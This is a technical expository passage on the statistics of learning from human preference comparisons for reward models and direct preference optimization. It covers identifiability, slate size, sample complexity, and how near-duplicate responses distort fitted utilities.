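People normally choose between responses to the same prompt, so their choices determine the scores only up to a constant for each prompt. Suppose a reward model gives 3.1 to an answer about tax and 1.4 to a poem. Adding 5 to the scores of all responses to the poetry prompt would fit the choices equally well. The choices therefore don't constrain the gap between the two scores, which comes from the network's architecture and training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, these constants don't affect the optimal probabilities, because a constant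 added to the score of every response to a prompt cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. But if a developer discards all responses scoring below 2, across all prompts, the constants affect which responses are discarded.

The slates for a given prompt must also link all its responses, directly or through other responses. If people compare A with B and C with D, but never compare A or B with C or D, the utilities of C and D can rise by the same amount without changing the likelihood. The responses can be drawn as a graph, with a line between any two that have appeared in the same slate. Zhu and colleagues point out that when this graph is connected, the only remaining freedom is adding the same constant to every utility, which the sum-to-zero condition removes.

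The estimated utilities may not be finite. If A beats B in all ten comparisons, the likelihood keeps rising as the utility gap grows, so it has no maximum. A gap of 3 gives each of these picks a probability of 0.95, and a gap of 5 gives 0.993. If B had won one of the ten, the estimated gap would be ln 9, or about 2.2. With more than two responses, the estimates are finite only if, for every way of dividing the responses into two groups, people have picked some member of each group over some member of the other. One remedy is to credit each side with an extra half win, which makes the gap after ten straight wins ln(10.5/0.5), or about 3.0. Others are to penalise large utilities or to cap them, but the estimate then depends partly on the size of the penalty or cap.

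### Predicting a comparison that nobody made

Suppose people compare responses A and B 100 times and pick A 60 times. They also compare B and C 100 times and pick B 70 times. The estimated utility gaps are

$$\hat u_A - \hat u_B = \ln\frac{60}{40} = 0.405, \qquad \hat u_B - \hat u_C = \ln\frac{70}{30} = 0.847$$

The utility gaps add up, so A is 1.253 above C, and the model predicts that people will pick A over C with probability $1/(1+e^{-1.253})$, or 78%. Multiplying the odds of 1.5 and 2.33 gives the same result, 3.5 to 1.

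The variance of an estimated gap is roughly one over the number of wins plus one over the number of losses. The two sets of comparisons are independent, so their variances add:

$$\frac{1}{60}+\frac{1}{40}+\frac{1}{70}+\frac{1}{30} = 0.089$$

The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is 0.30. A 95% interval for the gap between A and C runs from about 0.67 to 1.84, which corresponds to a probability between 66% and 86%.

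This interval accounts only for chance variation in the 200 choices. Nobody has compared A with C, so the prediction depends entirely on the model. Replacing Gumbel noise with Thurstone's normal noise leaves the prediction at about 78%, but allowing people's preferences to differ can change it greatly. Suppose 30% of people rank the responses A, B, C, 30% rank them C, A, B, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Then 60% prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, as observed, but only 30% prefer A to C. Other mixtures of rankings fit the same data with everyone preferring A to C. A million more comparisons of A with B and B with C would narrow the model's interval almost to a point, but could not rule out any of these mixtures.

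A hundred direct comparisons of A with C would be a better use of annotators' time. If people picked A in 78 of them, the 95% interval would be about 69% to 85%, slightly narrower than the one from 200 indirect choices, and it would not depend on utility gaps adding up. Longer chains give less precise estimates because each link adds variance. Chierichetti and colleagues designed their algorithm for learning multinomial logits to arrange comparisons so that only short chains connect the responses whose weights it needs to compare.

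### Learning from many prompts at once

In many preference datasets, one person or a handful of people judge each pair, and no response appears in more than one pair. If only one person has judged a pair, fitting a separate utility to each response would make the gap between the two utilities grow without limit, because one response won their only comparison. Utilities fitted this way also could not be used to predict choices among responses outside the dataset.

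A reward model avoids this by computing every utility from the same parameters. Suppose that in 1,000 prompts the two responses differ only in whether they answer the question in the first sentence, and people pick the one that does 650 times. Although no single prompt gives a usable estimate, all of them together give a weight of ln(650/350), or 0.62, for answering at once. The model then predicts a 65% preference for such answers on prompts it has never seen. Pooling the prompts this way is valid only if the feature adds the same utility on every prompt. Readers may like a direct answer to a question about train times and dislike one to a request for a mystery story. A neural network can learn such exceptions because it builds its own features from the prompt and the response together, but only if its training data include prompts where the exceptions occur.

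For a pair in which people chose $w$ over $l$, the reward model's gradient is

$$\big[1 - P(w)\big]\,\big[\nabla r(x,w) - \nabla r(x,l)\big]$$

where $\nabla r$ is the change in the score for a small change in each parameter. The first factor means that surprising choices have the most influence. A pair that the model already predicts with 95% confidence has a weight of 0.05, and a pair in which the person picked the response given only a 5% chance has a weight of 0.95. A mistaken click on an easy pair therefore pulls on the parameters nineteen times as hard as a correct one.

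Estimates that are good on average can still be poor for the responses that matter after training. Zhu and colleagues constructed an example with four responses in which an analyst who fits by maximum likelihood and then selects the highest-scoring response loses at least 0.1 in expected utility, however many comparisons are available. A response that rarely appears in the data can score too high by chance, and an analyst who selects the highest score is then likely to pick it. They propose subtracting a margin for uncertainty from each score, with larger margins for kinds of response that are poorly represented in the data. They see the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model as a rough way to do the same.

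### Scores for generated images

An early reward model for images used choices from slates that mostly had more than two images. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, extracted 25,205 choices by 2,659 people from the Discord image bot described earlier. Of the slates, 23,722 had four images, 953 had three and 530 had two, for a total of 98,807 images. No user contributed more than 267 choices.

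The team started from CLIP, a network that converts texts and images into lists of numbers so that matching texts and images get similar lists. They trained it further to raise the similarity between the prompt and the chosen image and lower it for the other images in the slate, which are the same directions as the multinomial logit's gradient. The resulting Human Preference Score is 100 times the cosine similarity, a measure of agreement that is at most 1. To select images for training a generator, the team later converted the scores of all images made from the same prompt into probabilities with the softmax, the machine-learning name for the multinomial logit formula. A difference of 0.01 in cosine similarity is therefore one unit of utility, or odds of 2.7 to 1.

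On 5,000 of the choices, the fitted model predicted the chosen image 43.5% of the time, compared with 26.1% for random guessing, 33.1% for the best unmodified CLIP model, and 42.0% for human predictors. The human figure suggests that other people can't see much of what decides a user's choice. This accuracy depends only on which image gets the highest score, so it doesn't measure whether the probabilities were right. Two models that always ranked the same image first would be equally accurate, even if one gave it a 30% probability every time and the other gave it 90%.

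PickScore, a later image model, again used pairs. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a website where people wrote prompts, saw two images at a time and picked one or declared a tie. In a pilot, they also tried slates of four without ties and pairs without ties, but pairs with ties produced more engagement and better agreement between raters. After each pick, a new image replaced the rejected one, so the comparisons for a prompt were linked by the images that were kept.

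The team fitted a softmax over the two images to 583,747 examples and treated a tie as half a pick for each. They also weighted each example in inverse proportion to how often its prompt occurred, so that a few heavily used prompts wouldn't dominate. PickScore reached 70.5% on 500 test examples, where a prediction earned half a point if either it or the user's answer, but not both, was a tie. The Human Preference Score got 66.7%, people other than the original user 68.0% and a random baseline 56.8%. These percentages are higher than the 43.5% above largely because it is easier to predict a pick from two than from four.

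### Training the language model directly

Direct preference optimization (DPO) maximises the same likelihood. Its expression for utility comes from the exact solution of the training objective given earlier, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) writes as

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. It runs over every text the model could write in reply to prompt $x$, so nobody can compute it. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the utility of a response in terms of the trained model:

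$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The second term is the same for every response to a prompt. It is the free constant that choices cannot determine, and for that reason it drops out of the choice probabilities. Write $h_j$ for the remaining term, with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the optimum:

$$h_j = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_j \mid x)}$$

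Substituting $h_j$ for the utility in the multinomial logit, and taking minus the logarithm of the probability of the chosen response $w$, gives the loss for a slate of any size:

$$L = -\ln \frac{e^{h_w}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{h_j}} = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq w} e^{h_j - h_w}\Big)$$

If the slate contains only $w$ and one rejected response $l$, the sum has a single term, and

$$L = \ln\big(1 + e^{-(h_w - h_l)}\big) = -\ln \frac{1}{1+e^{-(h_w-h_l)}}$$

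which is the loss in the original paper, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

Before training, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so every $h_j$ is zero and the loss is the logarithm of the slate's size, which is 0.69 for two responses and 1.39 for four. The first step on a slate of four raises the log-probability of the chosen response with a weight of $0.75\beta$ and lowers that of each other response with a weight of $0.25\beta$. The update again has the form of chosen minus expected, now applied to the log-probabilities of the responses.

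Tang and Feng derive this loss from the multinomial logit and extend it to rankings by adding one such term for each successive pick. Others had used similar formulas without interpreting them as a model of choice. *Follow the Winners* (de Vries, Lawrence and Dai, 2026) points out that DPO's developers had already sketched a Plackett–Luce version in an appendix.

Tang and Feng also compared training on the whole slate with splitting it into pairs. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the top two of five responses, once with the ranking loss and once with ordinary DPO on all the pairs that the top two implied. In automated comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, the model trained with the ranking loss beat the reference answers 47.7% of the time, and the model trained with DPO beat them 38.5% of the time. After correcting for length, the figures were 40.1% and 33.0%.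 A reward model ranked the training responses and GPT-4.1-mini judged the results, so no person made any of these choices.

Some feedback consists of several good responses in no particular order. *Mult-DPO* (Zhu, Steck and colleagues, 2026) studies this case in recommender systems, where a user may have liked five films and ignored twenty. The Plackett–Luce probability that the liked items all rank above the rest is a sum over every possible order of the liked items, which means 120 orders for five items. *Mult-DPO* replaces this sum with the probability that independent logit choices, one per liked item, pick each liked item exactly once. For two liked items out of four with equal utilities, the exact probability is 1/6 and the substitute is 1/8. The substitute is never above the exact probability, so minimizing the new loss minimizes an upper bound on the exact loss. With a single liked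 item, the two probabilities are equal and give the loss derived above.

DPO has the same problem of infinite estimates. When one response has won every recorded comparison, the loss keeps falling as $h_w - h_l$ grows, and training can widen this gap without limit by reducing the probability of the rejected text towards zero. Raising $\beta$ doesn't prevent this; it only reduces the change in probabilities needed to produce a given gap. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) mentions related work on the same weakness, namely that the Bradley–Terry model does not guarantee a unique optimum in DPO. In practice, the outcome depends on when training stops.

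### How many choices, and how large a slate?

For pairs, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in the estimated weights is at most

$$C\,\sqrt{\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of comparisons and $C$ does not depend on either. Halving the error takes about four times as many comparisons. The bound measures error in the directions in which the compared responses differ. If all the pairs in a dataset have equal lengths, a small error by this measure is compatible with a badly wrong weight on length.

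The constant can be large because lopsided comparisons carry little information about the utility gap. The information in one comparison is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the better response wins. This is 0.25 for an even contest and 0.0099 when one side wins 99% of the time, so measuring the gap equally well takes about 25 times as many comparisons in the second case. In many proofs, the constant therefore grows exponentially with the largest possible utility. Recent work shows that this growth is partly avoidable if the aim is to find good responses, since a learner doesn't need to know exactly how much worse a poor response is. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) prove in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* that, under the Bradley–Terry model, learning from choices between pairs can be as statistically efficient as observing the rewards directly.

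Full rankings of $K$ responses should be more informative than pairs, but the first bounds didn't show it. The one in Zhu, Jordan and Jiao has an extra factor of $K^4$ under the square root, so it gets worse as slates grow. They call this dependence likely loose. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, obtain a bound that improves with slate size. They measure how much utility is lost by using the response that looks best after $T$ rankings in place of the one that is best. If every slate has $K$ responses, the leading term of their bound, up to logarithmic factors, is

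$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{KT}}$$

and they prove that no method can do better than the order of $d/(K\sqrt{T})$. By the first formula, going from two responses to four halves the number of slates needed for the same guarantee.

The method chooses each slate of responses to reduce uncertainty and needs a complete ranking of every slate. In tests on two collections of questions with multiple answers, performance improved as slates grew from two to seven responses. However, a reward model supplied the rankings in these tests, and people may not rank seven long answers as reliably as they pick between two.

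A single pick from a larger slate helps much less. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) proves that the number of picks needed to find a nearly best item among $n$, with an error of at most $\varepsilon$, grows as

$$\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2} \ln \frac{1}{\delta}$$

whatever the size of the slates. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) reaches the same conclusion for ranking all the items, and shows that if people report their top $m$ in order, the number of slates required falls by a factor of $m$.

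These results describe rates of growth and ignore constant factors. The second derivative of the log-likelihood gives the constants for a simple case, in which analysts draw slates at random from a large set of equally good responses. The information in one pick from $K$ responses is then proportional to $1 - 1/K$, which is 0.5 for a pair and 0.75 for a slate of four. One pick from four therefore gives 1.5 times as much information as one pick from two, and a pick from any slate, however large, gives less than twice as much. A full ranking of four consists of picks from four, three and two, which add up to 1.92, or 3.8 times the information in one pairwise choice. Reading four responses takes about twice as long as reading two, so single picks from four give slightly less information per unit of reading time than pairs do, though only slates larger than two can test whether the odds stay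 constant.

If the model is true, the odds between two responses do not depend on the rest of the slate, so splitting larger slates into pairs does not bias the estimates. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao prove that for full rankings the split and unsplit fits both converge on the true weights, and that the unsplit fit is more precise in large samples. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, splitting worked better because their algorithm then needed fewer approximations to choose slates. A more common mistake is to treat the pairs as independent evidence. One pick from four responses becomes three pairs, and treating them as independent makes the standard errors about 30% too small when the four responses are equally popular.

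Chierichetti and colleagues aim to predict the choice probabilities in every possible slate, which is more demanding than finding the best response. Accurate estimates for the full set don't guarantee accurate predictions for smaller slates. Suppose three responses have true shares of 90%, 5% and 5%, and an analyst estimates 90%, 7.5% and 2.5%. Each estimate is within 2.5 percentage points of the true share. When the first response is removed, the other two should split 50 to 50, but the estimates imply 75 to 25.

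They prove that reaching this goal for $n$ responses with a fixed accuracy takes a number of choices proportional to $n \ln n$ if the analyst can use earlier answers to decide what to compare next. If all the slates are fixed in advance, it takes at least on the order of $n^2 \ln n$ choices, roughly $n$ times as many. The most informative comparisons are between responses of similar popularity, and an analyst who doesn't know which these are has to cover all the pairs. Slates of two are enough to achieve these rates, and larger slates cannot improve on them. Most preference datasets have slates fixed in advance, but a reward model with shared features may need far fewer choices than a method that treats every response separately.

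Rarely chosen responses also take many choices to rank under other random utility models. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) considers a broad class of noise distributions that includes the Gumbel and the normal. For single picks, its bound on the expected number of choices needed is proportional to $1/(P_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2)$, apart from a logarithmic factor. Here $P_{\min}$ is the smallest choice probability. If the least popular of four responses gets 1% of the picks instead of 25%, the bound is at least 25 times as high.

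All of these guarantees assume that people choose as the stated model requires. If they don't, more data makes the estimates more precise, but the values they converge to depend on which slates people saw. In the earlier example of people who would all switch from the third response to the first, the true odds of the first against the second were 1.65 in the slate of three and 2.26 in the pair. With equal numbers of choices from both slates, the maximum likelihood estimate of the odds converges to 1.95, which is wrong for both slates. With the same preferences but nine out of ten choices from the slate of three, it converges to 1.71.

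## What happens when several responses say nearly the same thing?

Debreu made his objection in a 1960 review of Luce's book. Blavatskyy's *Debreu's choice model* (2024) recounts his example, a choice among a Debussy quartet, Beethoven's eighth symphony, and the same symphony under a different conductor. Suppose a listener picks the Debussy over either version of the symphony 60% of the time and doesn't care who conducts. The odds are 1.5 to 1 against each version, so when all three are on offer the formula gives the Debussy a probability of 1.5/3.5, or 43%. The formula therefore predicts that adding the second version raises the listener's chance of choosing Beethoven from 40% to 57%.

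The famous version of this example uses vehicles instead of music. A commuter drives half the time and takes a blue bus half the time, and then the operator adds a red bus that is otherwise identical. The commuter should still drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time, but the formula gives each option a third.

Debreu's example was a thought experiment, though later papers sometimes list it beside experimental results about people, as *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) does. Debreu's example is persuasive because the formula's prediction is so implausible when two options are interchangeable.

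Xu and colleagues apply the objection to language. In their example, three messages are offered as guesses at a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". If half the population prefers dogs, "dog" and "cat" should each get half the picks when they are the only two options. When "feline" is added, the formula with equal utilities gives "dog" only a third. But if cat lovers choose at random between the two synonyms, "dog" still gets half and the others get a quarter each, so the odds of "dog" against "cat" rise from 1 to 2.

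Each person in this example has fixed tastes and picks a favourite, so the choices fit a random utility model and satisfy regularity. But the assumption that the random terms are independent across responses fails, because anyone who likes "cat" more than average also likes "feline" more than average.

Developers who collect choices between texts face near-duplicate options more often than transport planners do, and notice them less, because they commonly fill a slate by sampling one language model several times on the same prompt. Halpern and colleagues point out that a model's probability tends to concentrate on a few kinds of answer, each of which can appear with different wording, order or length. The number of copies of an answer in the slate then depends on how the developer sampled and filtered the responses as well as on the answer's merits. If a model gives one answer 80% of the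 time and another 20%, 41% of slates of four will contain only one of the two answers, and another 44% will contain three versions of one and one of the other.

Copies don't distort the odds between answers when every answer has the same number of them. If the slate has two versions of each answer, each answer's picks split in half, so the ratio between answers stays the same. Yellott's argument assumes this kind of balance, with ten cups of every drink on the tray. Sampling from a language model rarely produces equal numbers of copies.

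### One population and five question formats

Suppose $y_1$ and $y_2$ are paraphrases of one answer and $y_3$ gives a different answer. In the population, 60% prefer the paraphrased answer and 40% prefer $y_3$. Nobody cares which paraphrase they get, so people choose between the two, or rank them, at random. Xu and colleagues use this population to compare choices between pairs of responses with choices from all three. The same people could also rank the responses, and an analyst could split the three-way choices or the rankings into pairs. This gives five ways to estimate the same utility gap.

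| What people do, and how the analyst fits it | Evidence on $y_3$ against $y_1$, per 100 people | Fitted $u_3 - u_1$ | Higher utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose within pairs | 40 to 60 | ln(2/3) = −0.41 | $y_1$ (right) |
| Pick the best of three | 40 to 30 | ln(4/3) = 0.29 | $y_3$ (wrong) |
| Pick the best of three, split into winner–loser pairs | 40 to 30 | ln(4/3) = 0.29 | $y_3$ (wrong) |
| Rank all three, fitted with Plackett–Luce | successive picks | ln(1/2) = −0.69 | $y_1$ (right) |
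| Rank all three, split into all pairs | 40 to 60 | ln(2/3) = −0.41 | $y_1$ (right) |

In the slate of three, the 60 people in the majority split evenly between the paraphrases, 30 each, while all 40 in the minority choose $y_3$. The formula cannot represent a group whose favourites compete with each other, so it must treat $y_3$ as more attractive than $y_1$, even though 60 of the 100 people would choose $y_1$ if those were the only two responses.

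More generally, suppose a fraction $p$ of people favour an answer that appears in $m$ versions, and the rest favour an answer that appears once. Each version in the first group gets $p/m$ of the picks, so the order comes out wrong whenever

$$\frac{p}{m} < 1 - p, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p < \frac{m}{m+1}$$

If the majority splits evenly between two versions of its preferred response, it must make up more than two thirds of the population for each version to be chosen more often than the minority's single response. With three versions, it must make up more than three quarters.

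Splitting each pick into pairs doesn't help, because the information is already missing. Somebody who picks $y_2$ produces two pairs, $y_2$ over $y_1$ and $y_2$ over $y_3$, but neither shows that this person also prefers $y_1$ to $y_3$. Half of the people who prefer $y_1$ to $y_3$ are therefore absent from the comparison of those two responses, because they picked the paraphrase $y_2$. Xu and colleagues suggest that turning picks into pairs could be more robust, while warning that it may have other flaws, but for this population it gives exactly the same wrong answer.

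Full rankings contain the missing comparisons. The 30 people who put $y_2$ first put $y_1$ second and $y_3$ last, so after splitting the rankings into pairs, $y_1$ beats $y_3$ by 60 to 40, as in a direct comparison.

The Plackett–Luce fit reaches the right order by a different route. After the first pick, the 60 people in the majority choose between the remaining paraphrase and $y_3$, and all of them take the paraphrase. If each paraphrase has a weight of 1 and $y_3$ has a weight of $w$, the expected number of times $y_3$ wins a pick must equal the observed 40:

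$$100\,\frac{w}{2+w} + 60\,\frac{w}{1+w} = 40$$

The solution is $w = 1/2$, which gives $y_3$ 20 expected wins at each stage. It actually wins 40 first picks and no second picks. The fitted model therefore ranks the responses correctly but predicts that 20% of people would choose $y_3$ first, when 40% do. It also predicts that 33% would choose $y_3$ over $y_1$, when 40% would.

Splitting rankings into pairs, as the InstructGPT developers did, therefore protects against this error. Splitting single picks into pairs, as was done with Community Alignment's four-way choices, gives no protection, although near-duplicates are less likely in that dataset because its designers deliberately sampled diverse responses.

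Training can magnify the difference between the formats. If the starting model writes $y_1$ and $y_3$ equally often and the penalty is $\beta = 0.1$, the optimally trained model would write $y_1$ about 58 times as often as $y_3$ with utilities from pairs. With utilities from picks among three, it would write $y_3$ about 18 times as often as $y_1$.

### When training favours the minority

Xu and colleagues prove a general result for slates that a language model fills at random. There are two types of response and two groups of people. Everyone likes all the responses of their own group's type equally and gets nothing from the other type. A fraction $p$ of people belong to the majority. Each of the $K$ places in a slate independently receives a response of the majority's type with probability $z$, and the reward model gives one score to each type. For slates of three or more, training favours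 the minority's type if

$$p < F(z) = \frac{z - z^K}{1 - z^K - (1-z)^K}$$

As the number of records grows, the trained model's probability of writing the majority's type then goes to zero. The result holds both for training with a separate reward model and for direct preference optimization (DPO). The probability goes to zero because the objective in the proof gives reward more weight as the dataset grows, so the penalty for leaving the starting model becomes negligible. With a fixed penalty, training would still shift probability towards the minority's type, but not all of it.

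$F(z)$ is the average share of majority-type responses in mixed slates, which are slates that contain both types. Only mixed slates count, because slates with a single type give no information about the gap between types. The denominator, $1 - z^K - (1-z)^K$, is the probability that a slate is mixed. The numerator is the average share of majority-type responses across all slates, $z$, minus the contribution from slates made up entirely of them.

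Suppose the analyst starts the fit with equal utilities for both types. The model then predicts that majority-type responses will win a fraction $F(z)$ of the picks from mixed slates, while they actually win a fraction $p$. If $p$ is smaller than $F(z)$, the gradient (observed picks minus expected picks) lowers the utility of the majority's type. Because the log-likelihood is concave, its maximum also gives that type the lower utility.

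A mixed pair always has one response of each type, so $F$ is 1/2 for any $z$. A majority is always more than half, so its type can't lose when slates are pairs. At $z = 0.8$, $F$ is 0.60 for slates of three, 0.66 for four and 0.78 for ten, and it approaches 0.8 as slates grow. With very large slates, the majority's type loses whenever the model writes it more often than people prefer it.

The paper's simulations use $z = 0.8$ and a majority of 60%, and average over a hundred runs. With pairs and enough data, the trained models consistently wrote what the majority wanted, but with larger slates they consistently wrote what the minority wanted. A majority of 60% is exactly at the threshold for slates of three, where the two types get equal utilities in the limit. It is below the threshold for slates of four, where the best fit gives the minority's type a utility about 0.30 higher.

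A starting model that already writes what most people want is therefore at greater risk of this error. At $z = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5 for every slate size, so the majority cannot lose. If the model writes the majority's type only 20% of the time, the threshold for slates of four is 0.34, and the error reverses, with the fitted utilities exaggerating how popular that type is.

The theorem describes an extreme population, since real readers aren't completely indifferent between responses of the same type and usually see some value in the other type. If everyone agreed about small differences in quality between paraphrases, the effect would be weaker, because the majority's picks would go to the best version. In the five-format example, if the whole majority slightly preferred $y_1$ to $y_2$, the picks would be 60, 0 and 40, and the formula would rank $y_1$ above $y_3$.

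### Log-probability as utility

Some training methods fail with near-duplicates even when people only see pairs of responses. These methods define a response's utility as the logarithm of the probability that the language model assigns to it. Xu and colleagues analyse two of them, inclusive learning and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). Inclusive learning aims for a model whose outputs reflect the range of preferences in the population, so if 60% of people want one answer, the model should give it 60% of the time. SLiC trains the model to assign the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one by a set margin.

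Take inclusive learning, and suppose the majority's answer has $n_1$ equally likely phrasings and the minority's has $n_2$. People choose a majority-type response over a minority-type one with probability $p$. Leaving aside the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the fit makes each majority phrasing $p/(1-p)$ times as probable as each minority phrasing. Adding up the phrasings gives the probability that the model expresses the majority's answer at all:

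$$P(\text{majority's answer}) = \frac{p\,n_1}{p\,n_1 + (1-p)\,n_2}$$

With $p = 0.6$ and ten phrasings of each answer, the probability of the majority's answer is 0.60, as intended. If the minority's answer has 100 phrasings instead, this probability falls to 0.13, and with 1,000 it falls to 0.015. People's choices between pairs are the same in all three cases. The method correctly learns how people compare two texts, but its output also depends on how many texts of each kind there are. Xu and colleagues prove that as the phrasings of the minority's answer multiply, the probability of the majority's answer goes to zero even with the penalty included, and that SLiC fails in the same way.

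They expect the effect to favour long responses. An idea that takes a thousand words to express can be worded in far more ways than one that takes ten, so a model trained like this would tend to produce the long answer even if most people preferred the short one. This prediction comes from the mathematics, and the paper doesn't test it on real language models.

DPO avoids the problem with pairs because its utility is the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability to the starting model's. If an answer has a hundred phrasings, the starting model has already spread the answer's probability over them, and the division cancels the effect. Training multiplies the probability of every phrasing by the same factor, so the answer's total probability changes by that factor, however many phrasings it has.

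### An experiment with simulated annotators

Xu and colleagues also tested whether a real reward model would make the error. They used a single prompt asking whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize and sampled 200 responses from each of two OpenAI models. They used half of the responses for training and validation and the other half for testing. GPT-3.5 typically answered in one short sentence. GPT-4 gave the same answer with some background about Oppenheimer.

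GPT-4 also simulated the annotators. For each query, it was told to choose either as someone who wanted a concise answer (with probability 0.3) or as someone who wanted to learn more (with probability 0.7). It picked a GPT-4 response about 70% of the time, whether it was choosing from two responses or four.

The team built two training sets of 800 queries. Every slate contained one GPT-3.5 response, along with one GPT-4 response in the first set and three in the second. They fitted a reward model to each set using the multinomial logit likelihood and averaged the results over three random seeds. The reward models were based on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. The test set had 1,000 pairs, each with one GPT-3.5 response and one GPT-4 response.

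The reward model trained on pairs predicted about 70% of the test choices correctly and almost always scored the GPT-4 response higher. The one trained on four responses per query predicted fewer than 50% correctly and tended to score the GPT-3.5 response higher.

This reversal follows from how the picks were shared. In the slates of four, the lone GPT-3.5 response received about 0.30 of the picks, while each GPT-4 response received 0.70/3, or about 0.233. The best fit therefore puts GPT-3.5 responses ahead by ln(0.30/0.233), about 0.25, although a large majority of the simulated annotators preferred GPT-4 responses. A reward model that always favoured GPT-4 would be right in about 70% of test pairs, and one that always favoured GPT-3.5 would be right in about 30%, so an accuracy below 50% fits a model that has mostly, but perhaps not entirely, reversed the order.

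The paper's explanation contains a mistake. It describes an annotator who picks a concise response over an informative one with probability 2/5, and states that under IIA this probability would rise to 2/3 with three informative responses. It would fall to 2/11, because each informative response would keep its odds of 3 to 2 against the concise one. An annotator who is indifferent among the informative responses would still pick the concise one with probability 2/5. To fit those choices, the formula has to overrate the concise response, which is the error the experiment found.

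The experiment shows that a neural network trained in the usual way makes the predicted error when its data contain the predicted pattern. It provides no evidence that human annotators produce the pattern, because the choosers were simulated and their instructions largely created the two groups and their indifference between responses of the same type. Xu and colleagues report that other prompts gave similar results, but they present results for only one prompt.

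The result also depends on every slate having the same composition. Because each slate of four contained three GPT-4 responses, the majority had to be 75% of the population for the fit to rank its preferred responses higher, and it was 70%. If the team had filled the slates at random from a mixture that was three-quarters GPT-4, the threshold $F(0.75)$ would have been 0.64, and the fit should have ranked the GPT-4 responses higher. When composition varies, the minority's answer has the extra copies in some slates, and these partly offset the others.

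### Near-duplicates in a dataset of pairs

Paraphrases cannot split the vote when people compare only two responses at a time. But the dataset can still contain more versions of one answer than of another. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that this imbalance can change the fitted utilities, including which response has the highest utility.

In voting theory, a rule is independent of clones if adding a copy of a candidate doesn't affect whether the others win. Robustness to approximate clones is a stricter version of this idea for utilities. A method has this property if adding a response very similar to an existing one leaves all the existing utilities almost unchanged and gives the two similar responses almost the same utility. The requirement applies when there is enough data for the recorded win rates to equal the true ones, since with less data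 the extra comparisons would be informative.

Standard fitting fails this test because of how it handles disagreement. If people compare every pair equally often and each response has its own utility, the fit ranks responses by their average win rate against all the responses in the dataset, a rule voting theorists call the Borda count. Adding a copy of a response changes the averages because the other responses' win rates now count it twice.

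In the proof, 40% of people rank three responses in the order $a, b, c$, 30% in the order $c, a, b$, and 30% in the order $b, c, a$. Each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, with weights of 100, 10 and 1 from favourite to least favourite. Over the whole population, $a$ beats $b$ 64% of the time, $b$ beats $c$ 64% of the time, and $c$ beats $a$ 55% of the time. If a response's comparison with itself counts as one half, its win rates add up to 1.59 for $a$, 1.50 for $b$ and 1.41 for $c$, so $a$ gets the highest utility.

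Adding an exact copy of $c$ changes the totals to 2.04 for $a$, 2.14 for $b$, and 1.91 each for $c$ and its copy. Response $b$ now has the highest total, even though no one's preferences have changed. It gains more from the copy than $a$ does because $b$ usually beats $c$, while $a$ usually loses to it.

The failure occurs only when the Bradley–Terry model cannot fit the win rates exactly. If it could, the same utilities would reproduce every win rate with or without the copy. This is why pairs worked in the five-format example. The paraphrases tie with each other and each beats $y_3$ by 60 to 40, so one set of utilities fits perfectly, and adding more paraphrases would leave the gap at ln(2/3). When people's preferences form a cycle, as in the proof, no set of utilities fits every win rate, and the number of copies affects which utilities fit best.

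*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example without circular preferences. Three people out of five prefer blue to red, so a fit to that pair alone puts blue ahead. Green is then added to the dataset, and all five people rank it immediately below red. Red now wins seven of its ten comparisons, two against blue and five against green. Blue wins six of its ten, three against each, so the standard fit puts red ahead.

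Green can stand for a slightly worse version of red, such as the same answer with a spelling mistake. Everyone who compares the two prefers red, which raises red's estimated utility above blue's. A dataset with many comparisons between good and flawed versions of one answer could therefore inflate the good version's estimated utility, even though every slate contains only two responses.

### Merging and reweighting

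If two responses are exact copies, the analyst can pool their comparisons and treat them as one response. Procaccia and colleagues note that this makes the standard fit unaffected by exact copies. Pooling helps little with generated text, because a model more often replaces an adjective or reorders a sentence than repeats itself word for word. Merging responses above a similarity threshold doesn't fully solve the problem either, because a tiny change in wording can move a response across the threshold and abruptly change the utilities.

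Their alternative weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses it represents. A network turns every response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar texts lie close together. The weight $w(y)$ is the fraction of the space that lies nearer to $y$ than to any other response in the dataset. The fit multiplies each comparison's term in the log-likelihood by the weights of both responses, and multiplies the penalty on a response's utility, which discourages large values, by that response's weight.

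In one example, each response is a point in a square. Responses at three of the corners have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth response very close to the third changes the weights to 0.34, 0.24, 0.025 and 0.395. The two neighbours together have a weight of 0.42, little more than the third response had alone, and the other weights change only slightly. The neighbours split their combined weight very unevenly, but this hardly matters because people's choices about them are nearly the same.

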